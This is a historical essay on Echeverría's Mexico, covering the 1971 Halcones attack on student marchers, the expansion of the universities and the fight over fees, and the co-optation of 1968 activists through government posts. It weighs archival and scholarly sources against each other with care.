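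The students had some warning of what might happen. On 4 November 1970, in the last weeks of Díaz Ordaz's term, about a thousand students and workers had set out from the same part of the city. Riot police turned them back, and then about 150 young men in civilian clothes attacked them with bamboo poles two metres long. Students came to call these men the *Halcones*, or Falcons.

The authorities prepared for the 10 June march with some care. Rafael Delgado Reyes, a member of the Halcones, later told the DFS that his chief had gathered the group three days before the march and told them to break it up at any cost. Another member said his unit had stayed in barracks from the morning of the 9th. At 7.45 on the 10th the Central Military Hospital asked for two more surgeons in case people were wounded, and the defence minister ordered military clinics to treat injured city policemen until further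 notice. By noon police agents had counted about 1,850 men around the Santo Tomás campus, with anti-riot vehicles and fire engines. About sixty of the men were Halcones carrying placards of Che Guevara to pass as demonstrators.

The march left at 4:55. The DFS estimated 8,000 marchers and another police agency 5,000, while a student pamphlet claimed 30,000. Doyle estimates about 10,000. Several of the released prisoners walked at the front, including Guevara Niebla. A line of riot police stopped them after a short distance because they had no permit. Manuel Marcué Pardiñas, a magazine editor whom the government had also imprisoned over the 1968 movement, answered that the constitution was the only permit they needed. The marchers sang the national anthem, and the police stood aside.

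Soon afterwards, on the Avenida San Cosme, dozens of young men jumped out of buses and pick-up trucks and ran at the crowd with poles, chains and truncheons. According to CNDH (2025), others came in ambulances or out of the Normal metro station and opened fire. Scores of policemen watched. Halcones already inside the march had the task of telling their commanders when to attack.

The Halcones used rifles as well as poles. Delgado Reyes said that his company went in with only poles, that students shot at them, and that one man then fetched an M-1 carbine from their truck. He said each truck carried one, and that a grey car brought more ammunition when theirs ran out. He had a motive to say the students fired first, but his account of the carbines fits an American intelligence report that the group had a hundred M-1s. The prosecutor's researchers add that the Halcones had several units in the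 area, that none knew what the others were doing, and that some shot at each other.

Government photographers recorded much of this. In *The Massacre of Corpus Thursday*, del Castillo Troncoso (2024) compares their pictures with those of the press. One picture shows a group of Halcones from inside a car, with the driver's hands on the wheel, which indicates how freely agents moved among them. An agent drew an arrow on another, pointing to a rooftop where, according to the file, there were snipers. Officials first used that picture against the students, but del Castillo Troncoso takes it as proof that the government had put the snipers there. His reading is more likely, given who controlled the area, but the arrow alone does not identify the men on the roof.

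In 1968 agents had seized newspapers' photographs at night, after the shooting. This time the Halcones beat photographers, including men from newspapers loyal to the government, and smashed cameras in the street. The photographers' association complained publicly to the president, so the existence of the Halcones was soon common knowledge. Armando Salgado, an independent photographer, took the day's most famous picture, which shows a Halcón shouting as he runs with a kendo stick. Within days security agents kidnapped Salgado, and they tortured him to learn how he had reached a guerrilla leader he had recently interviewed.

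### How many died

Nobody has a reliable death toll. In September Echeverría acknowledged "several dead". Doyle gives about 25, and Miller (2012), also writing for the National Security Archive, calls 25 to 30 the usual range. The Mexican government published *Volvimos a salir* (2021), by de los Ríos Merino, Getino Lima and Necoechea Gracia, for the fiftieth anniversary. Its opening pages give 37 documented killings and describe the true number as unknown. The special prosecutor cited between 45 and 80 deaths when he charged Echeverría in 2004. The highest figure comes from the embassy, which noted in December 1971 that some estimates exceeded 100 "killed or 'vanished'".

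The estimates differ partly because of how they treat people who "vanished." Halcones entered hospitals after the attack and took away wounded people, so hospital records would miss some of the victims, but some of those taken may have turned up alive in police cells. The figure of 37 is the safest to use, as a minimum, because it rests on documented cases. The larger numbers are possible, but the embassy did not name the source of its figure, and the prosecutor's range is so wide that it probably wasn't based on a list of names.

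### Who the Halcones were

The embassy dated the group to September 1968 and believed the students had helped bring it about. One of the CNH's six demands was the abolition of the riot police, and a force in civilian clothes let the government control demonstrations without them. The prosecutor's researchers found no founding document. In their account, Alfonso Corona del Rosal, the mayor who had bargained with the FNET in 1968, picked the best fighters from the porras and put them on the payrolls of the city's cleaning and parks departments. Corona del Rosal denied this to *Excélsior* in 1971, asking who would have ordered him to do such a thing. Colonel Manuel Díaz Escobar, deputy director of general services in the city government, ran the group, and its members called him "the Teacher".

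American and Mexican sources describe the recruits differently. According to a clandestine American report, they were students, the sons of people friendly with PRI officials who had Echeverría's confidence, and they received pay, some university education and "the assurance of a bright future in the PRI". But most of the men who later gave statements to the Mexican police were former soldiers, several from the parachute brigade, and the army had thrown some of them out for misconduct. Delgado Reyes joined because a friend from the army invited him. Mario Efraín Ponce had left night school in the first year for lack of money. The men earned about 60 pesos a day, and instructors up to 100.

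Both descriptions may be accurate. The group had to sit in on lectures and also win street fights, so it needed two kinds of men, and CNDH (2024) describes a mixture of soldiers, policemen and youths from the capital's poor districts. The police statements probably overrepresent the poor ex-soldiers, because many of the men came to police attention only when they turned to robbery after the group broke up, and students with a future in the party had less reason to do that. The government was buying the loyalty of both kinds of men much as it did elsewhere, by paying wages to those with few other prospects and offering careers to the rest.

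Estimates of the group's size range from 800 to 3,000. Members knew each other only by nicknames. They trained every morning on waste ground at San Juan de Aragón, on the edge of the city, where they ran an assault course and practised boxing, karate and kendo, the Japanese art of fighting with staves.

Some of them trained abroad. In January 1971 the foreign minister, Emilio Rabasa, asked the American ambassador for police training, and Díaz Escobar explained that the men wanted to learn crowd control, hand-to-hand combat and how to deal with student demonstrations. The embassy knew he commanded the Halcones and warned Washington that the trainees might come back to lead them. The State Department agreed to go ahead because this was the new government's first substantial request. It suggested that the men also visit other forces, such as the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, so that the blame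 would be shared if anything went wrong.

The first five trainees, including Díaz Escobar's son, left for Washington on 8 March and were not due back until 9 July, so the American course cannot have prepared anyone for the June attack. But Leopoldo Muñiz Rojas, a karate instructor, told the DFS that he was one of forty Halcones sent abroad in February, and that his group returned from Tokyo on 7 May. He had studied kendo with the Japanese police and then taught it to the others. A month later, the Halcones attacked the march with kendo sticks.

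### Three explanations

Echeverría blamed a plot by "emissaries of the past" inside his government, according to INEHRM's *A 50 años del halconazo*, and many newspapers speculated that conservatives had staged the attack to bring down a president who gave in to students. There is some support for this. On 30 June the embassy reported that a group of conservative politicians was meeting secretly to plot Echeverría's overthrow. The group included Díaz Escobar and Alfonso Martínez Domínguez, who had been mayor until two weeks before. But Martínez Domínguez's anger at losing that job is poor evidence of what he had planned before he lost it.

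Díaz Escobar's later treatment also counts against a plot. He went back to the army and, according to a senior city official who testified in 2003, drew his city salary until February 1973. Echeverría then posted him to Chile. Echeverría would probably not have treated him so well if he believed Díaz Escobar had tried to overthrow him.

In 1979 the magazine Proceso published Martínez Domínguez's claim that Echeverría had prepared the killing "to kill two birds with one stone", by punishing those who wanted to provoke him and getting rid of a mayor who overshadowed him. The American deputy chief of mission, Jack Kubisch, also thought that the mayor might have been "set up for his fall". But a Mexican president could dismiss the capital's mayor whenever he chose, so Echeverría did not need a massacre to do it. It seems more likely that he took advantage of the attack to remove a rival than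 that he ordered it for that purpose.

The State Department's analysts found neither theory convincing. They thought it more likely that Echeverría was playing a "double game", meeting student demands while supporting the Halcones as a counterweight to the struggle committees. They suggested that he may have approved the attack out of anger, because the students insisted on marching after all he had done for them. Kubisch wrote that some deaths were to be expected, and that officials may have decided the attack was the best way to prevent another ten weeks of demonstrations like those of 1968.

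The double-game explanation fits the evidence best. For months before June, the government had been paying friendly students and hiring men to beat the others, so the attack continued an existing policy on a much larger scale. Echeverría knew about the Halcones. In January the deputy foreign minister, José Gallastegui, had told the embassy that the police training had the president's full blessing, and the man in charge of it was the Halcones' commander. On 10 June, as del Castillo Troncoso shows, Gobernación's agents sent the president reports that named the group and described what it was doing. Martínez Domínguez, who had reason to lie, quoted Echeverría as saying beforehand that the students "want to test my government, but we are going to teach them a lesson".

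None of this shows that Echeverría ordered anyone killed. Doyle found no "smoking gun" in the American documents, and in December 1971 the embassy was still unsure whether he had personally approved the use of the Halcones. Del Castillo Troncoso holds him responsible for the massacre without qualification, but a narrower conclusion is safer. He very probably knew that the Halcones would break up the march and let them do it, but he may not have expected so many deaths. The November before the march, the Halcones had used poles to scatter a thousand people, and the police reports mention only a couple of injuries. Any officials who expected the same result in June were at best reckless, because the crowd was about ten times the size and there were loaded carbines in the trucks.

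The embassy's assessment of 28 May warned that too much force against students would polarise opinion and revive memories of Tlatelolco, and that it was in Echeverría's interest to keep campus unrest from reaching that point. He made real concessions, giving way on nearly everything in Monterrey, but on the understanding that students would not ask for more. When students in the capital treated his concessions as a reason to do so, the Halcones attacked them.

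### The report that never came

The attorney general's office at first blamed the deaths on a fight between rival student groups and did not mention the Halcones. The newspaper La Prensa printed a photograph of the attackers under the headline "Student Scuffle". On 14 June unions and peasant leagues filled the Zócalo to cheer Echeverría. The next day Martínez Domínguez and the chief of police resigned. In the short term Echeverría won the backing of several prominent intellectuals, including the novelist Carlos Fuentes and Octavio Paz, who had resigned as ambassador in protest at Tlatelolco.

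The US government helped keep part of the story quiet. On 17 June the embassy urged the State Department to prevent any publicity about the police training. A week later Rabasa assured the Americans that Mexico had taken "stiff measures" with the press. When Senator William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked for details of the programme, the State Department could truthfully reply that the first trainees had not yet gone home.

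Echeverría promised a full investigation by the attorney general, Julio Sánchez Vargas, who resigned in August without having produced one. The embassy called the job "especially sensitive" because many senior officials, including the president, had been involved in the government's support for the Halcones or had known of it, and students and the press were generally aware of this. That month the government began a campaign against the porras, which the embassy thought was meant largely to draw attention away from the missing report. Students published their own account of the attack at the end of August. The embassy doubted that the government could punish the officials who had resigned even if it wanted to, since they "know too much about the complicity of other senior officials".

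On 1 September, in his first annual address, Echeverría spoke of a student demonstration "broken up by armed shock-troops" and again promised the report. Congress interrupted the speech with applause 81 times. By late December the ambassador had concluded that the government never meant to publish the report.

The genocide charge of 2004 was the last attempt to try Echeverría for the attack. The time limit for homicide charges had run out in 1985, according to Miller, but Mexican law allowed thirty years for genocide, counted from the end of his presidency in 1976. In 2005, a judge rejected the charge.

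The Halcones left the payroll with severance pay. A week after the attack, the embassy had already wondered how the government would control radical students without them. It reported that many responsible Mexicans doubted Echeverría's appeals for unity would win over the more politicised students without much larger economic and social changes, and that they expected repression to continue for some time. Some of the radical students had by then decided that peaceful marches were useless, and they joined the armed groups.

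## What did the government gain from expanding the universities?

Few students took up arms after June 1971. Most went on studying, and Echeverría's government created many more university places for them. Vega's 1997 thesis on university funding, *Las instituciones que norman el financiamiento a la educación universitaria en México*, reports about 252,000 students in higher education in 1970 and 545,182 by 1976. The 1976 figure may be too high, since universities' federal money depended largely on how many students they reported. Levy, in *University Autonomy in Mexico* (1979), cites Education Ministry figures that imply about 440,000 first-degree students in 1975. Even this lower figure means growth of about three-quarters in five years.

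Vega describes the spending as part of Echeverría's shift from repression to co-optation, though the Halcones are evidence that repression continued. On this view, university places, teaching salaries and grants absorbed a generation that might otherwise have gone on protesting. Levy, a political scientist at Yale, thinks the government had much less choice. It wanted students to pay for part of their education but could not make them, and it kept paying because it feared the disorder they could cause. If Levy is right, the spending gave the government less power over the people it paid, because it could not freely withdraw benefits from troublemakers.

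### New colleges, new campuses and more money

In 1971 UNAM opened three Colleges of Sciences and Humanities, upper-secondary schools in and around the north of the capital, and added two more in 1972. *Un Paternalista al mando* (Aguilar Sánchez, 2020), a study of students' letters to Echeverría, lists the expansion that followed. UNAM built five campuses for degree courses away from its crowded main site, at Acatlán, Aragón, Cuautitlán, Iztacala and Zaragoza. The government founded the Colegio de Bachilleres, another group of upper-secondary schools, and the National Council of Science and Technology, which funds research and postgraduate grants. In 1973 it created the Metropolitan Autonomous University (UAM), a second large public university for the capital.

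The new upper-secondary colleges committed UNAM to further growth, because pupils from its own schools could go on to its degree courses without competing for entry. According to Levy, well over half of its university-level students entered this way. Pupils who started in 1971 therefore had a claim on a university place three years later, at about the time UNAM began opening the new campuses.

Money grew faster than student numbers.

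| Measure | Early in the term | Late in the term | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher education's share of the federal education budget | 16.4% (1970) | 21.4% (1975) | Levy |
| UNAM's share of the federal education budget | 7.7% (1970) | 8.7% (1975) | Levy |
| Government's share of UNAM's income | 90.8% (1971) | 94.7% (1976) | Levy |
| Federal subsidy to public universities, after inflation | 100 (1971) | 318 (1976) | Vega |
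| UNAM's share of that subsidy | 86.0% (1971) | 62.2% (1976) | Vega |

By Vega's figures, the federal subsidy per student rose by roughly half in real terms. The universities gained less than that overall because some of the federal money replaced other funding. In the state universities, the federal share of income rose from 23.2 to 53.6 per cent between 1971 and 1976, while the state governments' share fell from 58.8 to 38.2 per cent and the universities' own earnings fell from 18 to about 8 per cent. UNAM's budget grew more than sixfold over the term before adjusting for inflation, from 565 million to 3,580 million pesos, but the provincial universities were catching up.

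### Applicants the government inherited

Much of this growth would have happened under any president who did not restrict admissions. Vega attributes it to the expansion of secondary schooling. Upper-secondary enrolment rose from 106,200 in 1960 to 388,400 in 1970, and lower-secondary enrolment from about 235,000 to 1.1 million. The number of Mexicans aged 20 to 24 was also growing, by 3.9 per cent a year in the 1970s, but university enrolment grew several times faster. The demand for places came mainly from young people who stayed at school longer, most of whom had started secondary school before Echeverría took office.

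Even so, a government can turn applicants away. Levy notes that in the same years West Germany made qualified applicants wait for places in popular subjects, Sweden froze numbers at its existing universities, and some South American regimes forced enrolment down. Mexico's government set stiffer entrance requirements at the Polytechnic, which it ran directly. Echeverría's successor, José López Portillo, tried to steer school-leavers into technical training, and enrolment growth slowed to 7.6 per cent a year. Demography explains why so many people applied in the early 1970s, but not why the government let nearly all of them in.

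### How far this was patronage

Vega thinks the government gave the universities money in exchange for legitimacy and fewer conflicts. The timing partly supports this. In 1972, the first full year after the Halcones attacked the student march, the federal subsidy to state universities rose by 248 per cent and UNAM's by 27 per cent, the largest increases of the sexenio. But the marchers came from the capital, where UNAM is, and its increase was much smaller. The government may have had more reason to spend the money on preventing another dispute like the one in Monterrey.

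Echeverría wanted credit for the new university places. In his 1974 annual address he put UNAM's enrolment at 260,000, while the university's yearbook recorded 217,535. The expansion won him little affection at UNAM, and students heckled him when he visited the campus in March 1975.

The government's funding terms do not look much like patronage, because they left officials little discretion. Vega cites Levy's later calculation that student numbers accounted for 85 per cent of the growth in the federal subsidy. Rectors settled money matters in person with the education minister, which left some room for favours, but the government did not demand particular results. UNAM received a lump sum for its running costs and had to account for very little of it. After inflation, its annual subsidy had not fallen since 1961, not even in 1969, the year after its students had insulted the president in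 the Zócalo.

The government did not use university funding for selective repression either. Under the funding rules, a university's budget did not depend on whether its students protested. The police and the porros punished individual activists, but this was separate from university funding.

Officials had more influence over teachers. Many of UNAM's professors also worked for the government or hoped to, which is why Levy considered flattery of those in power a real danger. The new campuses needed lecturers too, and presumably hired many people who had been students in 1968. The hope of a government post gave them more reason to keep quiet than a university salary did, since UNAM employed plenty of the government's critics.

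### The fees that students would not pay

Levy tests who was in charge by asking who won when the government and UNAM wanted different things. Tuition is his clearest case. UNAM's students paid about 16 dollars a year. Protests against a small increase brought down the rector in 1948, and the fee rose by only two dollars over the next three decades.

Díaz Ordaz's finance minister, Antonio Ortiz Mena, proposed that students pay part of the cost of their education through loans. The government called the scheme "educational insurance" to associate it with the popular social security system. Barros Sierra, then UNAM's rector, denounced it to the university, and the government shelved it.

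Echeverría revived the idea as a candidate. He called nearly free university education absurd and said that those who could pay should pay something. Within a year of taking office he set up CONAFE, a council of officials and businessmen, to look for private money and design loan schemes. Under the usual plan, students would pay what they could while studying and the rest from their later earnings. The biggest push came late in 1975, when Mexico hosted a Pan American congress on educational loans. Critics writing in the newspaper *Excélsior* called the loans "mercantilistic" and "authoritarian". UNAM never adopted them, and the government ended up paying a larger share of the university's costs than before.

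People who favoured fees all gave Levy much the same explanation for the failure: "The University is a powder flask; there would be a revolution." An under-secretary at the Education Ministry discussed moving money from the universities to primary schools, "but then we'd have to give more to the army also". This is one remark in one interview, but it is unusually direct evidence that an official saw spending on universities and spending on soldiers as alternative ways to keep order.

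Echeverría did not try very hard to impose university fees, which weakens the evidence that the government was beaten. As president he spoke about fees more vaguely than he had as a candidate. His education minister preferred to talk about diversifying the universities' income, and some officials in the ministry had reservations about fees or opposed them. Levy thought the government could almost certainly have imposed fees if it had been willing to accept the political damage. The students' power therefore lay in making that damage large, and nobody knows how large it would have been, because the government never tested it.

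The government was able to charge fees at the UAM because the new university had no older students with a privilege to defend and no upper-secondary schools whose pupils expected to move up automatically. The fees were about 400 dollars a year, 25 times what UNAM charged. A state university in Aguascalientes, also founded in 1973, charged fees too, and in 1975 it got 36 per cent of its income from outside government.

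The much higher fees for newcomers make better sense if the government wanted to save money and feared students who could already organise. It would have had little reason to charge them so much more if it had created places mainly to win gratitude. Vega suggests that the government also wanted to reduce the weight of UNAM, which was large enough to call the regime's legitimacy into question, by spreading students over new sites and institutions. That would fit the government's preference for dealing with small student groups.

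The education minister appointed the Polytechnic's head, so the school had no autonomy with which to resist him, yet it did not charge tuition either. This suggests that the students, more than UNAM's legal status, kept the government from imposing tuition. But UNAM's subsidy per student grew almost steadily and the Polytechnic's did not. Polytechnic students had been just as prominent in 1968, so fear of disorder does not explain the difference. UNAM probably benefited from negotiating its budget directly with the president and from having trained much of the political elite.

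### Who controlled UNAM

If the government expanded UNAM to gain control of it, the choice of rector should show that control. A fifteen-member governing board chose the rector by at least eight votes, and the university's own council elected most of the board. Levy retells a board member's account of the 1961 election, in which Ignacio Chávez had seven votes on the first day and won on the second, after the board member persuaded a colleague overnight. A president could have tipped such a vote with a telephone call, but he could not easily have imposed an outsider, because the law required a candidate to have served UNAM for at least ten years.

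Prominent academics told Levy that the board made its own choice and that any presidential interference was rare or indirect. They knew the process well, but as committed defenders of the university's autonomy they had reason to say that it worked. Levy acknowledges that the board could not have chosen an enemy of the president. In 1970 Barros Sierra turned down another term because he thought UNAM needed a rector with better relations with the government.

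Ordorika (2003), in *The limits of university autonomy*, disputes this picture. He interviewed 24 people from across UNAM's political spectrum and compiled 184 political biographies of its officials. Doctors, engineers and lawyers held the majority on the board from 1945 to 1998, and many board members were current or former government officials. Some members were openly willing to pass on "suggestions" from the president. In his view, the government constantly intervened in the appointment and removal of rectors, and UNAM's leaders depended on its support whenever they faced a conflict.

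Levy and Ordorika seem to contradict each other on fees and admissions. Levy says that UNAM kept entry open and fees low against the government's wishes, while Ordorika says that the government forced its admissions and tuition policies on UNAM. This may be partly because they have different years in mind. Some earlier rectors, including Chávez, had wanted a smaller and more selective university, and presidents who disliked riots did not always back them. Echeverría campaigned for fees as president, so Levy's account fits his term better. In both cases, someone in authority wanted to charge more or admit fewer students, but gave way because students might rebel. Ordorika argues that conflict inside the university keeps its leaders from simply following the government.

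### The fall of a rector in 1972

Pablo González Casanova, a leading sociologist, became rector of UNAM in 1970. He oversaw the opening of the new upper-secondary colleges and wanted teachers and students to have more say in running the university. After the attack of 10 June 1971, Echeverría dismissed senior officials. González Casanova was among the intellectuals who took the dismissals as proof that the democratic opening was real and urged others to support the president.

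UNAM became hard to govern in 1972. On 13 June the law faculty's struggle committee and a gang of porros had a gunfight in an auditorium, and two of the porros died. On 31 July a group of student teachers led by Miguel Castro and Mario Falcón seized the rector's offices and held them for a month. The head of the law faculty asked for the police. Aguilar Sánchez, drawing on an earlier history, says unnamed outsiders financed the occupation. UNAM's administrative workers then went on strike, and the rector, González Casanova, resigned before the end of the year. Levy reports that González Casanova thought the workers' demands were impossible to resolve and threatened the university's existence.

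Levy uses the case as an example of a rector who fell because of the university's internal politics, and says that most experts think such politics did more than the government to unsettle UNAM's leadership. But he also describes how presidents got rid of rectors in 1945, 1948 and 1965 by waiting until they were in serious trouble on campus and then withholding support. The same could easily have happened in 1972. Ordorika notes that progressives had a real presence on the governing board only around the rectorships of Barros Sierra and González Casanova, and argues that governments interfered to hamper democratic reform.

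The government's inaction is the most suggestive evidence. In 1968 it had sent the army to occupy the same campus, but in 1972 it let a small group keep the rector out of his own offices for a month. Officials may have been cautious, since they had good reason to stay off the campus after Tlatelolco. They may also have been content to watch the rector fail. The government had paid campus toughs before, so it is reasonable to suspect that it financed Castro and Falcón, but the evidence doesn't establish that it did. The outcome suited the government. González Casanova's successor, Guillermo Soberón, took office in January 1973 and let the police onto the campus that August.

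### Letters to the president

While student activists argued about who ran UNAM, other students wrote to Echeverría for help. Aguilar Sánchez went through 90 boxes of presidential correspondence and found 80 letters from students in the capital or their parents. Men wrote 54 of them and women 26. At least 25 of the students said they belonged to UNAM and 17 to the Polytechnic. Most of the letters date from 1973 and 1974, when the expansion was at its height.

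Most of the writers wanted a job, a grant or a recommendation. Efraín Peñaloza, an orphan, had won a place at UNAM's science faculty with an average mark of 9.6 out of 10, but could not afford to take it up. He asked for work at the state oil company so that he could study. Sebastián Vargas, the son of peasants, wanted a grant to study medicine and complained that he had written about five times without an answer. Roberto Quezada, who had left his architecture course at UNAM for lack of money, wrote that wherever he looked for work, people asked him, "Who recommends you?" An engineering graduate of the Polytechnic had met the same obstacle and asked the president to look into it. Juan Romero wanted a job in return for campaigning, with his friends, for a PRI candidate for Congress who was Echeverría's nephew.

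These letters qualify both explanations of the expansion. The writers did not threaten disorder, and they approached the president individually and in the humblest terms, which is the kind of relationship the PRI had always encouraged. But they were mostly asking for things the expansion had not given them. Low fees did not pay for food and rent, and a degree did not lead to a job without a patron.

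Aguilar Sánchez goes further and concludes that some students had lost sympathy with the student movement. The letters are poor evidence for that, because people asking a president for a job were unlikely to mention Tlatelolco, and students who despised him would not have written at all. Eighty letters are also a very small sample of a student population of several hundred thousand.

It is also unclear whether the letter writers got anything. The files contain no decision on any of the 80 requests, and only one writer mentions a reply to an earlier letter. Echeverría may not have needed to grant many of them. He later told the journalist Luis Suárez that he read many such letters himself and passed the others to government departments, and that people who wrote felt they had put their problem in the president's hands and had some hope. Giving people this hope cost the government much less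 than funding a university, and the hope, unlike a place at UNAM, depended on the president's goodwill.

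## Who took government posts, and what was expected in return?

Graduates such as Roberto Quezada looked for someone to recommend them. Echeverría wanted officials who had no patron except him, and he appointed a number of them straight to senior posts.

### Officials with no one else to turn to

Until 1970 an ambitious young man usually rose in one of two ways. He could work his way up through the PRI, serving one of its sectors and standing for minor offices, or make a career in the Finance Ministry or the central bank. Both took years, during which he acquired allies and a protector. Rousseau's *México*, a study of the governing elite between 1970 and 1995, explains how Echeverría let some newcomers skip all this. During his campaign he built up the party's institute for political, economic and social studies, whose meetings gave young specialists a quick introduction to politics and spared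 them the party's routine work. Once in office he concentrated his people in the Ministry of the Presidency, which was responsible for planning and coordinating government programmes, and the Ministry of National Patrimony, which supervised state companies.

Francisco Javier Alejo, an economist, became minister of National Patrimony in January 1975 without first building a base in the party or through elections. Ignacio Ovalle, a lawyer, worked at the Ministry of the Presidency and as the president's private secretary. Rousseau thinks their youth helped them understand a younger and more urban country, while their inexperience and lack of contacts made them dependent on the president. An official who had come up through the peasant confederation could fall back on it if he lost favour, but Ovalle had no such base. Echeverría could therefore expect loyalty without stating any terms.

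Patronage also became more centralized. Local bosses and union leaders had always had their own followings, but according to Rousseau, the president became the "great patron" as the ministries and state companies grew, and his following came to outweigh theirs.

Not all of these appointments were made in exchange for political loyalty. The economists at National Patrimony believed that the state should lead the economy, and some had taught this at university before joining the government. They had less power than their titles suggested, because the Finance Ministry still controlled the money. Rousseau imagines them lecturing finance officials on the virtues of the new policy and getting the reply, "Very interesting! But with what resources?" Because they depended on Echeverría, they could do little to help one another find jobs elsewhere when his term ended.

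### How many posts there were

Mexicans nicknamed Echeverría's government the *efebocracia*, or rule by youths. Rousseau calculates that 22.1 per cent of the cabinet was under forty, and that five of its members were under thirty when they took up their posts. She is presumably counting deputy ministers and later replacements too, since that percentage is impossible in a group of about twenty ministers. The oldest generation had a larger share, 28.5 per cent. Rousseau suggests that Echeverría chose both the young and men over 65 largely because they had little to lose by following him, whereas officials in mid-career had positions to protect.

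Not every young official was a former dissident. Mario Moya Palencia, the interior minister who claimed that the exiled student leaders had gone abroad to study, was under forty.

Among federal employees as a whole, 70.5 per cent were under forty in 1975. Mexico's population was young, so this figure is weak evidence of a change in policy without the equivalent for 1970. The growth of the state is clearer. Rousseau counts 84 state companies in 1970 and 845 in 1976. Country Studies reports that the government owned significant shares in more than 1,000 companies by the end of the presidential term, probably using a looser definition.

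Rousseau also reports that the public sector employed 4.8 per cent of the workforce in 1970 and 14 per cent six years later. She gives these figures in a footnote without naming an official series, so they are best treated as her own estimates. The share almost triples in six years, so the two figures may count different things. If only the second includes state companies, for example, part of the increase comes from a change of definition.

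Even if both figures are right, they do not show how many jobs the government had to give away, because it acquired hundreds of companies by buying out private owners. Workers at those companies became public employees without changing jobs, and had no reason to feel grateful to the president. The government certainly hired many graduates, but neither set of figures shows how many. Rousseau still describes the hiring as a strategy for co-opting the most disruptive groups, because the party's sectors had no proper place for the educated middle class.

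### Who had been in the movement

According to Country Studies, Echeverría gave posts to "thousands of intellectuals and young leftists" and brought prominent student leaders into his cabinet. It names none of these leaders. The claim seems to treat the young officials around the president, people who had marched in 1968, and the few who had led the strike as one group.

Rousseau notes that people associated some of the young officials with the movement, but she does not say which ones. The men she names rose through university teaching or Echeverría's circle, and nothing in her account indicates that they belonged to the CNH.

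Nobody has counted the ordinary participants who later worked for the state. There must have been many, since someone who was twenty in 1968 finished university just as the government was hiring. But a job as an engineer in a state company was co-optation only if it stopped the person from opposing the government, and employment figures cannot show that. In *Conciencia de la crisis*, an essay written ten years after the movement, Carrión, a Marxist researcher at UNAM, treats the dispersal of its leading participants into the state as evidence that it had been middle-class all along. He had hoped for a revolutionary movement, so he had reason to judge them harshly, but he admitted that nobody could tell, without risking slander, how far the intellectuals who joined the government were acting from opportunism, idealism, need or a bribe.

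The leaders are better documented. Rodríguez García, in *El poder y la izquierda de 1968*, a student thesis, follows the later lives of sixteen well-known figures of 1968. She relies mostly on a 1998 magazine feature and published interviews, so her list favours people who stayed famous and may miss some who quietly took a government job. None of the sixteen entered Echeverría's cabinet. The highest federal post she lists is deputy education minister, which Gilberto Guevara Niebla held for some months about twenty years later.

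Three of the sixteen did take federal jobs while Echeverría was president. One was Sócrates Campos Lemus, whose statement in army custody had badly damaged the CNH. After leaving prison in 1971, he coordinated the Plan Huicot, a development programme for Indigenous communities in western Mexico. He also represented a federal fund for farming communities in the state of Zacatecas and advised the agrarian reform ministry. In her 1978 essay *El movimiento estudiantil en 1968*, the writer Elena Poniatowska says he was on Gobernación's payroll. Both accounts could be true, since he could have held several posts, but Poniatowska cites no document for hers.

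Campos Lemus's government jobs seem more like a reward, or ordinary patronage, than an attempt to win over the movement. By then he had no followers to bring with him. The other leaders had turned against him, and according to Poniatowska he was never held in the political prisoners' cell blocks.

Luis Tomás Cervantes Cabeza de Vaca was a more valuable recruit. He had represented the agricultural college at Chapingo on the CNH as one of its most radical delegates, and the authorities had accused him of raising the red and black flag in the Zócalo. Soldiers tortured him and staged several mock executions. In about 1974, three years after his release, he went to work for Conasupo, the state company that traded in basic foods. Its director was Jorge de la Vega Domínguez, one of the two officials who had negotiated with the CNH on the morning of the massacre. Cervantes later held a post in the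 forestry administration and spent two years in the Lacandon jungle, where a general accused him of trafficking arms despite his government job.

The third was Eduardo Valle, known as *El Búho* (the Owl) for his thick glasses, which a soldier broke during his arrest at Tlatelolco. Valle began teaching at UNAM around 1974 and also became an adviser to a deputy finance minister. If the government post was meant to keep him quiet, it did not do so for long. By 1978 Poniatowska listed him among those who gave almost all their time to left-wing party work, and he later served in Congress as an opposition member. In the 1990s he advised the attorney general, publicly linked drug traffickers to senior figures in power, and fled the country.

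Two other men on the list came under suspicion of working for the government. Áyax Segura Garrido, a delegate from a teacher-training college, had a reputation for passing information to the police. Soldiers reportedly showed him photographs of his wife and children to make him testify as they wished. Sometime before 1978, while still a student at one of the new UAM campuses, he joined Gobernación as a special agent. His case is closer to police work than to co-optation, and the threat to his family seems to have come before the job.

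Marcelino Perelló, a Communist who represented UNAM's science faculty, took no post. But after the massacre he hid in the home of Andrés Caso, the government's other negotiator, where he gave a press conference and said the soldiers had at first fired blanks. He also urged students to go back to class. This damaged his reputation, and in early 1969 he left Mexico for more than ten years.

Most of the others stayed in opposition, and many earned their living by teaching. Raúl Álvarez Garín founded the magazine *Punto Crítico* with other writers. Pablo Gómez joined the Communist Party's central committee. While in prison, Luis González de Alba wrote a novel about the movement. Félix Hernández Gamundi worked at the Polytechnic's computing centre and later for a government research institute, but he also helped to edit *Punto Crítico*, so people on a public salary did not necessarily stop criticizing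 the government. These careers do not show whether officials had offered them anything better.

Heberto Castillo, the engineer who had at first refused to sign for his release, had more to give up than the students did, since he was an established teacher and had invented a building system. Poniatowska wrote that he could have lectured, written and kept his comforts, as left-wing intellectuals in Mexico usually did. Instead he founded the Mexican Workers' Party with Demetrio Vallejo, the railway leader whose freedom the students had demanded, and sat through many meetings with labourers and peasants. In her view, a man who organised workers risked his life, while a professor who gave revolutionary lectures risked his job.

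Echeverría continued to court students who neither held nor wanted government posts. According to Poniatowska, when a group in Baja California asked him for two buses, he gave them six. In Tijuana, a student named Dionisio Hirales made him observe a minute's silence for the dead of Tlatelolco and refused to let him include the soldiers. Poniatowska adds that Echeverría's bodyguards regularly beat the people he had tolerated in public, and that nobody would ever know whether he was aware of it. By 1978, one of the three Hirales brothers was in a Mexican prison, one was in Cuba and one was missing.

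### "Echeverría or fascism"

Famous writers who held no office could still be useful to the government if they vouched for the president. Several did so after the march of June 1971, and by the middle of 1972 the most prominent were Carlos Fuentes and Fernando Benítez, who edited *La Cultura en México*, the cultural supplement of the magazine *Siempre!*.

Their position became known by the slogan "Echeverría or fascism", which people often credit to Fuentes. The historian Enrique Krauze does so in *Gabriel Zaid, ingeniero social* (2025), an interview in Latin American Literature Today, and recalls that Benítez called it a "historical crime" not to support the president. Krauze seems to have attributed each man's remark to the other. Writing after the military coup in Chile, Benítez (1973) stated that he had declared in Tokyo, more than a year earlier, that Mexico's dilemma was Echeverría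 or fascism. This is the best evidence available because he was claiming an unpopular phrase as his own, though he may have been paraphrasing himself. According to King (2008), in *Política en Plural*, a study of Octavio Paz's magazine *Plural*, Fuentes told a New York journalist in 1972 that it would be a historical crime to leave Echeverría isolated.

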